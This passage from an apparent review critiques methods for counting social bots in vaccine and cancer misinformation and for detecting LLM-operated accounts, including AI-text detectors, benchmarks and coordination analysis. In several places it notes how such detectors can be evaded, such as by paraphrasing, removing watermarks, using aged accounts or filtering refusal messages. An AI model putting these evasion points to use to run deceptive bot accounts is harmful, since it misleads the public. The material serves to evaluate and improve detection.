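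Zhang and colleagues called 0.5 a conservative threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the audits. They did not report checking any flagged accounts by hand. The tweets they quote from "bots" mostly defend the vaccines, with claims that trials were rigorous, blood clots were rare, and President Biden was donating 500 million doses. A bot operator with a pro-vaccine agenda could have posted such tweets, but so could health agencies, news outlets with scheduling software, or enthusiastic citizens.

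At the same threshold, Weng and Lin (2022), in *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, reported that 29% of accounts were bots. They sampled COVID-19 tweets from one week in May 2021, when interest in the theory that the virus leaked from a Wuhan laboratory was high. Their figure is probably a share of tweets, because the 34,935 "accounts" with high scores, the 82,688 with low scores and the 2,495 without a score add up to 120,118, the number of tweets in the sample. If so, the comparable figure from Zhang's team is 11%, still far below 29%. The gap may be real because the topics differ, but neither paper includes the hand-checked accounts needed to tell how much of it is.

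In *Bots' Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks* (2022), Ruiz-Núñez, Segado-Fernández and colleagues studied Spanish-language tweets from December 2020 to April 2021 with the hashtags #yomevacuno ("I'm getting vaccinated") and #yonomevacuno ("I'm not getting vaccinated"). They used version 4 of Botometer with a stricter threshold of 0.76. In the results section, they report 162 bots among 2,583 accounts in the pro-vaccine network (6.27%) and 420 among 4,663 in the anti-vaccine network (9%). In the abstract, they give 14.31% and 16.19% for the same networks.

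The paper doesn't explain the difference. The higher figures may include accounts that Botometer could not score. Counting all of those as bots gives 14.2% and 15.8%, which are close to the abstract's numbers but not identical. The results section is the safer source, though later researchers have cited the abstract.

Ruiz-Núñez and colleagues also estimated impressions by multiplying each account's number of tweets by its number of followers. The flagged accounts accounted for slightly under 5% of impressions in the pro-vaccine network and 7.6% in the anti-vaccine network, somewhat less than their share of accounts. This method is cruder than Dunn's because it counts the same follower again for every tweet and doesn't show who the followers are.

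*Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn, 2026) cites published estimates from 0.86% to 45%. It takes the lower figure from *Bad Robot* (Egli, Rosati and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper about the #antivaxx discussion on Twitter, and the upper figure from a 2020 publication by Young.

Method alone can produce a range this wide, though real differences between conversations might also contribute. In *Bad robot* (2025), Egli, Lynn and colleagues applied two methods to one collection of 327,067 accounts that had tweeted about "anti-vaxx" in the year from December 2020. Twitter recorded the software used to post each tweet, so they first counted accounts that used a program with "bot" in its name, which gave 0.46%. Then they ran Botometer on the 286,428 accounts that were still accessible and counted those with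 a Complete Automation Probability of at least 70%. This gave 31.09%, nearly 70 times the first share.

Neither figure is a good estimate of how common deceptive bots are. An operator who wants an account to pass as human won't register a program called "vaccinebot", so the software method mostly finds people who are open about automation. The 31% figure is double the 15% base rate that Botometer's developers built into their probability.

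### Correcting the count

The correction for sensitivity and specificity described above, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, turns a flagged share $f$ into an estimate of the true share $\pi$. Suppose that Botometer had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% for the accounts that Zhang and colleagues studied. These values are illustrative, because nobody measured them for that population. Then

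$$\pi=\frac{0.0887+0.95-1}{0.80+0.95-1}=\frac{0.0387}{0.75}\approx 0.052$$

The true share of bots would be about 5.2%, or 5,300 accounts. Of the 9,122 flagged accounts, about 4,250 would be bots and 4,880 would be human.

At a lower specificity of 91%, the formula returns −0.2%, which is impossible as a share of bots. If all 102,844 accounts were human, Botometer would wrongly flag 9% of them, or 9,256, slightly more than it did flag. The result is therefore consistent with no bots at all. The table shows the corrected share for other specificities.

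| Specificity | True share at 80% sensitivity | True share at 40% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 97% | 7.6% | 15.9% |
| 95% | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| 93% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| 91% | 0% | 0% |

The correction can also raise the count. If specificity is high and sensitivity is low, the missed bots outnumber the falsely flagged humans.

Uncertainty about the true share of bots comes almost entirely from the detector's error rates. With more than 100,000 accounts, sampling error in the 8.87% is less than 0.2 percentage points either way. If a researcher tested the detector on 500 accounts known to be human and measured a specificity of 95%, that figure would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. At 80% sensitivity, the corrected share could then be anywhere from about 2.7% to 7.5%. Carefully checking a few thousand accounts would have improved the estimate far more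 than scoring another million.

Borrowing error rates from another study is risky. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's audit of version 3 implies a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of about 97.5% at the 0.76 threshold that Ruiz-Núñez and colleagues used. With those rates, the bot share in the Spanish anti-vaccine network would be 37%, four times the published figure. But the low sensitivity came mainly from self-declared bots, and there is little reason to think that bots arguing about vaccines in Spanish resemble them.

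Dunn's count is the one case here in which someone hand-checked a regular sample of the flagged accounts. This makes a different calculation possible, because the flagged share multiplied by the precision gives the share of accounts that are correctly flagged bots:

$$\pi=\frac{f\cdot\text{precision}}{\text{sensitivity}}$$

Dunn's team flagged 3.9% of about 5.1 million accounts as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil found some automation in five of the 121 flagged accounts they could inspect, a precision of about 4% even if all five count as bots. At that precision, bots would make up 0.2% of all the accounts if the detector caught 80% of them, or 0.8% if it caught 20%. These estimates are rough, because they rest on five accounts and the checkers could have missed convincing bots, but they are better grounded than the uncorrected 3.9%.

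### Comparisons that depend less on the threshold

Researchers often care less about the number of bots than about which side has more of them. A comparison holds up better than a count if the detector makes the same errors in both groups, because the false positives then cancel out:

$$\pi_1-\pi_2=\frac{f_1-f_2}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

In the Spanish study, the share of accounts flagged as bots was 2.7 points higher in the anti-vaccine network than in the pro-vaccine network. If the detector had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in both networks, the true difference in bot share would be 3.6 points. But if its specificity were 94% for pro-vaccine accounts and 91% for anti-vaccine accounts, there might be no bots in either network. A gap in specificity of that size is plausible, since the audits found much larger gaps between groups of politicians.

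Other studies differ on which side has more bots. *Social-Cyber Maneuvers During the COVID-19 Vaccine Initial Rollout* used another detector, BotHunter, and also found a higher share among anti-vaccine accounts. *Characteristics of Antivaccine Messages on Social Media*, a systematic review, reports that 77% of active Twitter bots were pro-vaccine. Egli and colleagues (2025) found that 59 of the 100 most active pro-vaccine accounts reached the 70% cut-off, compared with 20 of 51 on the anti-vaccine side. They conclude that the bots in this debate were largely benevolent and that earlier work may have overstated the threat.

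That conclusion assumes the Botometer scores are correct, but many of the 59 accounts may have belonged to people who tweeted often in defence of vaccines. The finding that many flagged accounts were not spreading anti-vaccine claims still holds, because Egli's team read the tweets themselves. A count of flagged accounts is therefore a poor measure of a health misinformation campaign, even before any correction for error.

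Claims that bots post more than their share need similar caution. The accounts Zhang and colleagues flagged were 8.87% of users and posted 11% of the tweets. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study of the measles vaccine debate after the 2015 Disneyland outbreak, in which likely bots were 1.45% of users and posted 4.59% of the tweets. But Botometer uses posting patterns to score how bot-like an account is. If heavy posting raises some humans' scores, the flagged accounts will post more than average even if none are bots.

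Pierri and colleagues avoided the threshold problem by comparing average bot scores instead of counting bots. They collected 294 million English-language tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from 2021 and used scores from BotometerLite, the version of Botometer that relies only on profile data. The median daily average was 0.22 for all vaccine tweets, 0.25 for tweets with links to low-credibility websites, and 0.26 for those with links to YouTube videos that had since become unavailable, which the researchers used as a sign of misinformation.

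The differences are small but statistically significant, as almost any difference would be with so many tweets. To check the scores, Pierri's team grouped accounts by score and found that Twitter later suspended a larger proportion of accounts in the higher-scoring groups (a correlation of 0.93). Suspension is weak evidence of automation because Twitter also suspended real people for breaking its rules on COVID-19 misinformation.

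The study's strongest result is that about 800 verified accounts received roughly a third of all retweets of low-credibility vaccine content, with Kennedy's account alone receiving 13.4%. These figures don't depend on a bot detector or its threshold, because Twitter recorded both verification and retweets. Bots could have supplied some of those retweets, but the original tweets came from prominent accounts that were open about who ran them.

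There is less evidence from Facebook. CIDRAP's *Ghosts in the machine* reports a study by Ayers and colleagues of posts about a Danish trial of face masks. Posts in the Facebook groups with the most bot influence were 2.3 times as likely to claim that masks harm the wearer, and 2.5 times as likely to promote conspiracy theories, as posts in the groups with the least. Comparing groups can't show whether bots brought these claims into the groups or bot operators chose groups where members already believed them.

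### Whether moderation reduced cancer misinformation

Karami and colleagues used bot scores to study whether Twitter's policies reduced cancer misinformation, and whether the policies worked on both bots and humans. They started with 81 cancer claims that fact-checkers had rejected, such as the claim that marijuana cures cancer, and collected 268,280 potentially relevant tweets by US users from 2011 to 2021. A text classifier with about 80% accuracy picked out the tweets that endorsed the claims. These tweets came from 96,836 accounts.

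Botometer returned scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for only 66.9% of these accounts. Most of the rest no longer existed or were suspended. Karami and colleagues counted the bots at every threshold from 2.5 to 4, in steps of 0.1. On average, 48.5% of the scored accounts were bots, and they produced 59.1% of the activity.

Averaging makes the result depend less on any one threshold, but it doesn't remove the detector's errors. As with the German party followers, a flagged share of about half could include many humans.

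The team then compared monthly totals before and after three policies began: removing accounts and content (February 2017), reducing the visibility of suspicious accounts and content (June 2018), and informing users through labels and media literacy campaigns (September 2020). Their statistical model accounts for seasonal patterns and estimates a lasting change in level after each date. The number of bots fell by 84% after the removal policy began, 87% after the reduction policy and 72% after the informing policy. Bot activity fell by 98% after the removal policy and 86% after the reduction policy, but did not change significantly after the informing policy. None of the policies had a statistically significant effect on the number of humans or their activity.

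The results for humans are too uncertain to establish that there was no effect. For removal, the estimate and its standard error are compatible with anything from a halving of human accounts to a nearly sixfold increase. For informing, they are compatible with a fall of about 85%. The published numbers therefore don't show that informing worked better on bots than on humans. For removal, the difference between bots and humans is larger and harder to attribute to chance.

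A deeper problem is that Botometer scores an account on its latest tweets, not its behaviour when it posted the cancer claim, and accounts that have fallen silent often score high. If someone tweeted in 2013 that cannabis cures cancer and stopped using Twitter in 2015, Botometer may well classify the account as a bot when a researcher scores it years later. A person who was still tweeting in 2021 is more likely to be classified as human. The number of accounts classified as bots would then fall from the early years to the later ones, even if Twitter had done nothing.

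Karami and colleagues could have tested for this by repeating the analysis without accounts that had gone quiet before the scoring, but they didn't. Suspended accounts are also missing from both the bot and human series, even though they are the most direct result of a removal policy. Twitter may well have reduced automated cancer misinformation after 2017, but this study can't show by how much, or that people were unaffected.

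All the tweets in the studies above date from 2021 or earlier, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The counts predate the widespread use of LLMs to run accounts, so they are almost no help in estimating how common LLM-operated accounts are now. Karami and colleagues recommend repeating their study with detectors built for such accounts. Some of the older clues would be easy to remove today. The #VaccinateUS tweets, for instance, contained odd word choices and irregular spelling, as one might expect from people writing in a second language, and an LLM could have corrected those errors in seconds.

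## Tests of detectors on text and profiles from language models

Researchers have few confirmed LLM-operated accounts on which to test detectors. They have therefore rewritten the posts of older bots, generated accounts in simulations, and reused fox8, a Twitter botnet whose accounts accidentally posted some of ChatGPT's refusal messages. The best detectors correctly classify roughly 90% to 99% of the accounts in these test sets. Much of that success depends on how the researchers assembled each set, and detectors with similar scores have done little better than guessing on unfamiliar bots.

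### Rewritten bots

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, ran an early test on TwiBot-20, a collection of Twitter accounts that predates ChatGPT. They had the language models LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT rewrite the bots' posts to sound human, suggest changes to the list of accounts each bot followed, or both. Then they ran existing detectors on the altered bots.

Their headline figure, a drop in performance of up to 29.6%, is easy to misread as the effect of rewritten text. It matches the fall in one detector's F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity:

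$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

The F1 of the detector BotRGCN fell from 0.766 to 0.539 after LLaMA2 changed which accounts the bots followed but not their posts. When LLaMA2 only rewrote the posts, BotRGCN's F1 rose slightly. Rewriting hurt BotPercent more, lowering its accuracy from 75.5% to 64.9% in the worst case. Averaged over all the manipulations, accuracy fell by 10.9% for BotPercent and 7.7% for BotRGCN.

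Feng and colleagues also used LLMs as detectors. They trained versions of ChatGPT on 1,000 labelled accounts, gave each version different information about an account, and combined their predictions by vote. The combination classified 89.9% of the original accounts correctly, and its accuracy fell by only 2.3% on the altered ones. Some of this robustness probably comes from account metadata, such as age and follower count, which every LLM-based detector had in the main comparison and which the manipulations didn't change. The altered accounts were also still old bots, with histories and habits that came from ordinary scripts.

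### How AI-text detectors score a post

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token and usually picks one of the likelier ones. People choose unlikely words more often. A detector can exploit this difference by running a post through an LLM of its own and averaging the log-probabilities of the $n$ tokens:

$$\bar{\ell}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

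A high average suggests that an LLM wrote the post. But people also write predictable things, such as "happy birthday to my wonderful mum", so most detectors compare the average with a baseline. Fast-DetectGPT compares it with the average for other tokens that the LLM could have generated at the same positions. Binoculars uses two LLMs and compares how unexpected the text is under one of them with how unexpected one model's predictions are under the other. GECScore instead has an LLM correct the grammar and measures how much the text changes, because LLM text usually contains fewer mistakes than human text.

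None of these methods needs training on labelled posts. Other detectors learn from examples of human and machine text, much as Botometer learned from labelled accounts. A company that runs an LLM can also embed a watermark, for example by making certain words slightly more frequent. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) points out that paraphrasing weakens watermarks and that anyone running an open-source model can leave them out.

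Short posts are hard because each token carries little information. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the average log-probabilities of LLM and human text, and $\sigma$ the variation from token to token. If tokens were independent and the averages followed a normal distribution, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With illustrative values of $\delta=0.5$ and $\sigma=2.5$, the AUC is 0.67 for a post of 10 tokens, 0.81 for 40 tokens and 0.98 for 200. If a better LLM halves $\delta$, the detector needs four times as much text for the same AUC. Yang and Menczer cite a theoretical result by Chakraborty and colleagues along the same lines: detection remains possible as long as human and machine text differ at all, but the amount of text it requires grows as LLMs improve.

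Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) measured how length affects the detection of realistic posts in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They started with 73,521 messages in 17 languages by 6,326 users of Reddit and Telegram. For each message, they gave an LLM a description of the user and the thread the user had replied to, and had it write a reply of similar length in the user's place. In half of the conditions, they also gave it the user's replies in similar threads. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and AI messages. Both messages in a pair answer the same thread, so a detector cannot succeed merely by learning that bots talk about different subjects.

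The table gives the AUC for single messages, by length. The last detector is RoBERTa, a small language model the researchers trained on their own pairs.

| Detector | Under 50 characters | 50–150 characters | Over 150 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.780 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.620 | 0.673 | 0.781 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the pairs | 0.920 | 0.976 | 0.990 |

Training the detectors made more difference than text length, but it helped most with text from the two LLMs that had produced the training pairs. On single posts from fox8-23, a dataset of the fox8 bots and an equal number of human accounts, the best of the trained detectors reached an AUC of only 0.72.

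The scores of detectors trained by other teams fell even more. One scored 0.999 on its original dataset and 0.620 on fox8-23, and another dropped from 0.974 to 0.582. *Machine Generated Text* (2022), a survey that predates ChatGPT, reported that detectors' success on social media posts depends heavily on the data used to train the generator and the detector.

Larger LLMs and more background on the user made messages harder to recognise. When the LLM was given examples of how the user had replied in similar threads, RoBERTa's AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.953. Its AUC for Chinese was only 0.733.

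### From single posts to whole accounts

An AUC of 0.72 for one post is poor, but an account usually has many posts. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the post scores for each account in fox8-23, their best detector reached an AUC of 0.989. With only 20 posts per account, the AUC was about 0.97.

If the posts were independent and their scores followed a normal distribution, averaging $n$ of them would give

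$$\text{AUC}_n=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right)$$

For $\text{AUC}_1=0.72$ and $n=20$, the formula gives 0.995. The observed 0.97 is what it gives for about 10 independent posts. A shortfall is expected because posts from one account resemble each other. Someone whose natural style looks like an LLM's will score high on post after post, and collecting more posts won't correct the error.

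This is a considerable improvement on 2023, when Yang and Menczer found that AI-text detectors could not effectively separate the same bots from humans. It is also better evidence than most benchmark scores, because the detector was not trained on any fox8 accounts and so could not have learned that botnet's peculiarities.

The human half of fox8-23 makes the test easier than the real task, though. Yang and Menczer wanted to be confident that people had written the tweets, so they took those 1,140 accounts from older bot-detection datasets, with tweets collected years before ChatGPT. The dataset therefore contains nobody who asks a chatbot to tidy up a post, translate it or make it sound more confident. Many people now do, and a text detector would tend to flag them, but the 0.989 doesn't measure how often.

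The bots were also unusually careless. The researchers found the network because some of its accounts had published ChatGPT's refusals. The bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors that do well on these bots may do poorly on more advanced ones.

### Simulated accounts

Simulation avoids the problem of uncertain labels, since the researchers create the bots themselves. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BotSim*, collected a year of activity from six news forums on Reddit, including the profiles and comments of 1,907 human users. They added 1,000 bots run by GPT-4o-mini. The model gave each bot a persona, read the forum, and chose whether to post, comment or keep browsing. The bots' task was to pass as ordinary news readers while spreading disinformation about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and US politics, rather than health.

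The resulting dataset, BotSim-24, was hard for most existing detectors. About 66% of its accounts are human, so a detector could reach 66% accuracy by labelling every account human. A neural network from 2019 that reads only text scored 50.8%. The best method based on profile data and activity counts reached 77.5%. The researchers also asked several LLMs to judge accounts by their text. GPT-4-turbo reached 70.8% when given five labelled examples, and every other result in this LLM test was below 60%.

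Detectors that use the network of replies did best, with BotRGCN reaching 89.9%. Qiao and colleagues found that part of this advantage came from the simulation. They had recorded the humans' activity beforehand, so bots could reply to humans but humans could not reply to bots. A network detector can learn to flag accounts that never receive a human reply. When the researchers reversed the direction of randomly chosen links, accuracy fell, and it was lowest when about half were reversed. Convincing bots on a real forum would get human replies, so 89.9% is probably higher than BotRGCN would reach there.

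Ng and Carley (2025), in *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, used GPT-4.1-mini to generate 77,037 tweets by 45,745 accounts arguing about a fictitious song contest. They compared these accounts with real ones, using statistics from about 200 million X users, whom an earlier study had sorted into bots and humans.

| Average per post | Generated accounts | Real bots | Real humans |
|---|---|---|---|
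| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mentions of other users | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Negative words | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Positive words | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |

On these measures, the generated accounts differ from both groups far more than real bots differ from real humans. Some of the gap may come from the measurement, since three positive words per thousand posts seems too low for music fans. Even if the differences are genuine, an older detector may miss them. Tiny-BotBuster, which its developers had tested on political bots, gave the generated accounts an average bot score of only 0.36. It had learned to recognize the traits of older bots, and these accounts were unusual in other ways.

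Many of the differences also depend on the instructions the LLM receives. When Ng and Carley gave it more detailed instructions, the reading level of its posts matched that of real users' posts, and its use of negative words rose to about a third of theirs. A detector that relies on flat emotion or extra hashtags would therefore catch operators who accept the LLM's default style but miss those who instruct it more carefully. The unusual shape of the generated network, in which accounts clustered in stars around a few popular ones, came from a separate program that used a fixed rule to choose who interacted with whom. When the researchers relaxed the rule, the network looked more like a real one, although its measurements still differed.

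### Profiles and account history

*TRACE-Bot* reports the highest scores on LLM-driven accounts, with 98.46% accuracy on fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24. Its detector combines profile data, a compressed record of the account's actions, and the output of two AI-text detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR. GLTR checks how highly an LLM would have ranked each word.

The developers removed one kind of data at a time to see which kinds mattered. The table shows the accuracy with each kind of data alone.

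| Data used | fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 98.46% | 97.50% |
| Profile data only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| Tweets only | 82.24% | 79.50% |
| Actions only | 88.16% | 55.00% |

Profile data alone did as well as the whole system on one dataset and better on the other. The analysis of actions and AI text, the most novel parts of the design, didn't measurably improve detection. The record of actions was nearly useless on BotSim-24, where an LLM decided what each bot did. This result doesn't support the idea that LLM-driven bots repeat recognizable patterns of actions, although BotSim-24 is based on Reddit, which has no direct equivalent of the retweets the method was built around.

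The score on fox8-23 is probably inflated, because the data on the human accounts were collected between about 2017 and 2019 and the data on the bots in 2023. Any account in the dataset opened in 2020 or later must therefore be a bot, and the detector's profile data include the creation date. This shortcut can explain only part of the result, since Yang and Menczer found that most of the bots were more than seven years old. Other profile fields could also reveal the period. For example, the detector uses an account's time zone, which Twitter stopped supplying to outside developers in 2018, so the field may be filled in for some of the humans and empty for the bots.

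Several unrelated detectors also scored 96% to 98% on fox8-23, which suggests that the dataset is easy. On the test set of only 456 accounts, *TRACE-Bot*'s detector got seven wrong and the runner-up got nine.

Nobody has measured how much of the 98.46% depends on the age of the data. A researcher could test this by replacing the human accounts with ones from 2023, ideally people who tweet about cryptocurrency. BotSim-24 offers a partial check, since its humans and bots cover the same twelve months and profile data still gave 99%. But one LLM wrote all 1,000 bots' usernames and descriptions, so the detector may have learned patterns specific to that model. *TRACE-Bot* swaps BotSim-24's human and bot counts, so its account of how the developers balanced the two groups cannot be right as written.

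Katyal's study provides more direct evidence for the value of account history. Account-history features gave an AUC of 0.977, against 0.830 for content features. Katyal also altered the bots' content to imitate what an LLM might do. In a mild version, a program edited their tweets so that links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters occurred at human rates. The content classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 on the test accounts to 0.785. In a harsher version, Katyal replaced the bots' content measurements with values drawn from the human accounts, and the AUC fell to 0.466.

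Katyal describes 0.466 as well below chance, but with 314 bots and 416 humans in the test, random scores would often give a result that far from 0.5. Such a result is expected if the features no longer carry any information. The account-history classifier scored 0.981 in both versions because none of its features depends on the text.

Neither version used an LLM, and the content classifier was weak. It used twelve simple measurements, such as the number of words and exclamation marks, from one profile description and one tweet. Trokhymovych and colleagues got far better results by using the text of many posts per account. The two studies used different accounts, so their AUCs aren't directly comparable, but Katyal's 0.830 is a poor guide to how well a classifier can perform using text.

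The verified badges that 46% of the humans had, against 1% of the bots, explain little of the account-history score on their own. Removing the badge and five other profile features barely changed the AUC, from 0.981 to 0.980. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because prominent people stand out in other ways. A typical human account in this dataset had about 9,800 followers, and a typical bot about 175. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few huge accounts.)

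The fox8 botnet shows how purchased or otherwise aged accounts could evade this method. Katyal's threat model assumes that operators create their own accounts, and it excludes stolen accounts and bots that lie dormant for years. In Katyal's data, the average human account was 6.6 years old and the average bot 3.9 years old. Most fox8 accounts were over seven years old, so they would pass as human on age, the most important feature in Katyal's combined model. Their low follower count, 74 on average, might still reveal them, but a rule strict enough to catch them that way would also flag many ordinary people. Katyal writes that no public, manually labelled dataset of LLM-driven bots exists, but fox8-23 has been public since 2023 and would be an obvious dataset for testing the method.

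### People against adaptive bots

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* examines how well people detect bots, since they might notice things that a detector misses. The data came from a five-day experiment on DartPost, a social media site built for research. Of 225 recruits, 86 took an active part. They shared the site with 80 bots in four campaigns, three of them related to health: one praised the US government's response to COVID-19, one promoted a Medicare policy, and one promoted the safety of genetically modified food.

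The bots were controlled by a program that used reinforcement learning, meaning it learned from rewards when its bots gained followers or shifted opinion and from penalties when an automatic detector suspended them. The program could change what the bots did and when in response to activity on the site. The researchers describe no LLM in the bots' design, so the experiment tests detection of accounts that adapt but doesn't show how well detectors catch accounts that write like an LLM.

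At the end of each day, participants named the accounts they suspected. On the first day they made only five reports, all wrong. They did better from the second day on but didn't improve further, perhaps because nobody told them whether they had been right. Over the five days they named 42 of the 80 bots at least once. Of the accounts that only one person reported, 47% were bots. The share was 63% for accounts with two reports and 86% for those with four, though only seven accounts received exactly four.

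The researchers reached the 67% precision and 64.5% accuracy mentioned earlier by giving more weight to reports from participants with a better record. They based the weights on the true labels of the same accounts, so these figures are somewhat inflated. When every report counted equally and one was enough to flag an account, precision was 57.5% and accuracy 58.4%.

These figures also appear to come from a test on the 80 bots and the 86 active participants, not on all 305 accounts on the site as the researchers say. Nearly half the accounts in such a test would be bots. People wrongly flagged about 20 of those 86 participants. With the same error rates on a site where 5% of accounts were bots, only about one flagged account in ten would be a bot.

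Combining people with detectors helped a little. The researchers retrained the detectors on some of the experiment's accounts and tested them on the rest. The best combination of detectors alone reached 77.7% accuracy, and adding people's reports raised it to 79.5%. Precision rose from 83% to 87%, while sensitivity stayed at 67.5%. The test set was so small that the gain in accuracy amounts to about three more accounts classified correctly. The researchers also report an F1 of 0.801 for another way of combining people and detectors, well above any other method. But the published precision of 0.741 and sensitivity of 0.746 for that method give an F1 of 0.743, slightly below the best single detector's 0.749.

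There is little direct evidence on whether people can spot LLM-operated accounts. Qiao and colleagues report that human annotators struggled with BotSim-24. They also cite a 2017 study, done years before LLMs could write a convincing post, in which annotators correctly labelled fewer than 24% of social spambots.

### Why benchmark scores drop in the field

Before retraining, the detectors in the DartPost experiment did much worse than on their usual benchmarks. The table gives results for two of them, BotBuster and a random forest called RFS, each trained on three public datasets.

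| Detector | Training data | Accuracy on that dataset | Accuracy in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotBuster | cresci-2017 | 97.1% | 51.9% |
| BotBuster | caverlee-2011 | 89.9% | 42.9% |
| BotBuster | twibot-2020 | 81.9% | 55.8% |
| RFS | cresci-2017 | 95.7% | 38.5% |
| RFS | caverlee-2011 | 86.0% | 51.3% |
| RFS | twibot-2020 | 74.6% | 47.4% |

RFS was at a disadvantage because the bots had trained to evade that type of detector. BotBuster's accuracy still dropped to about chance, even though it did not have this disadvantage. DartPost itself probably contributed, because every account was new and started with only a handful of connections, so features such as account age and follower count were of little use to a detector. Training on accounts from the experiment raised RFS's accuracy to 71.9% and BotBuster's to 60.5%, which suggests that much of the problem was unfamiliar data.

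Scores on fox8-23 have the same weakness. All 1,140 of its bots belong to one botnet, and *TRACE-Bot* split them at random between training and testing. Its detector therefore only had to recognise more members of the botnet it was trained on, which is easier than recognising the unfamiliar botnets in the audit by Reubold and colleagues.

The detector in *TRACE-Bot* has a precision of 98% on fox8-23, partly because half the accounts in that dataset are bots. Its results imply a sensitivity of 98.7% and a specificity of 98.2%. With the same error rates, its precision would fall to 53% in a conversation where 2% of accounts were bots.

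Benchmarks of real accounts also include only bots that somebody has already found. If the fox8 operators had filtered out ChatGPT's refusals before posting, their accounts might never have entered a dataset or counted toward any detector's measured sensitivity.

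## Tests of timing and network signals

Coordination detectors look for suspicious patterns across groups of accounts. For example, a group of accounts that swap usernames in rotation is unlikely to be doing so by coincidence, even though a single account changing its name is unremarkable (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020, *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*). These detectors need no labelled bots for training, so they avoid the labelling errors that distort detectors such as Botometer.

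Tests of timing and network signals assume that legitimate users' actions are to some degree unique, an assumption that the review *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes as central to the approach. It is less useful for detecting varied LLM personas. It is also less true when patients and activists organise, because they sincerely post the same things at the same time.

### From shared traces to clusters

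One of Pacheco's case studies concerned the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns targeted during the Syrian civil war. The researchers had data on 11,669 Twitter accounts. They suspected that coordinated accounts would retweet the same tweets, so they compared the accounts' retweets. They excluded accounts with fewer than ten retweets because one or two matches are weak evidence of coordination.

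Next they gave each account a list of the tweets it had retweeted and weighted every entry, so that popular tweets counted for less. If account $a$ retweeted tweet $t$ a total of $f_{a,t}$ times, and $n_t$ of the $N$ accounts retweeted it at all, the standard form of this weight is

$$w_{a,t}=f_{a,t}\,\log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

They then measured the similarity of every pair of accounts as the cosine of the angle between their lists:

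$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_t w_{a,t}\,w_{b,t}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_{a,t}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t w_{b,t}^2}}$$

The result is 0 for two accounts with no retweets in common and 1 for two with identical lists. Pacheco's team kept the strongest 0.5% of these ties, grouped the accounts those ties connected, and read what each group had retweeted. One large group had spread messages supporting the White Helmets and another, attacks on them.

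The same procedure works with other traces:

| Trace | Minimum activity | Ties kept | What the clusters contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usernames that several accounts had used | 10 records per account | All | 7,879 accounts, including some that hijacked names |
| Images about the Hong Kong protests | 5 tweets with images | Strongest 1% | 315 accounts in one cluster for the protests and two against |
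| Order of hashtags before and after the 2018 US midterms | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags in a day | All identical sequences | 1,809 accounts, many of them calling for gun control |
| Posting times in cryptocurrency discussions | 8 messages | Strongest 0.5% | Price-manipulation schemes, spam and advertising |

Pacheco's team could obtain bot scores in three of the five case studies. In two of those three, most of the coordinated accounts had low, human-like scores. The scores came from versions of Botometer and share its errors, but they are what one would expect if people ran many of the accounts. Coordination detectors can therefore find accounts run by paid staff working together, which bot detectors aren't designed to flag. Finding a cluster doesn't establish that any account in it is automated.

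Keeping a fixed percentage of ties is convenient, but the detector will always flag some ties, because some would be in the strongest 0.5% even if every account acted independently. To judge whether a tie is suspicious, a researcher needs to estimate how much overlap chance alone would produce.

### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose that two accounts each share 20 links out of 1,000 equally popular ones, and that 8 of the links are the same. If the accounts chose independently, they would have 0.4 links in common on average. The probability of 8 or more is

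$$P(X\geq 8)=\sum_{k=8}^{20}\frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{980}{20-k}}{\binom{1000}{20}}\approx 6\times 10^{-10}$$

or about 6 in 10 billion. For two accounts that a researcher already suspected, this would be overwhelming evidence of a connection. But a detector that searches 100,000 accounts compares 5 billion pairs, and about three of them would reach 8 by luck. Raising the requirement to 9 links cuts the expected number of lucky pairs to about 0.05, so the sheer number of comparisons is a manageable problem.

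Popular links are a much larger source of chance matches. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 links are widely read news stories, and every account takes 10 of its 20 links from those stories and the other 10 from the remaining 980. The accounts still choose independently within each set. About 2% of pairs would then share 8 or more links, or 100 million pairs instead of three.

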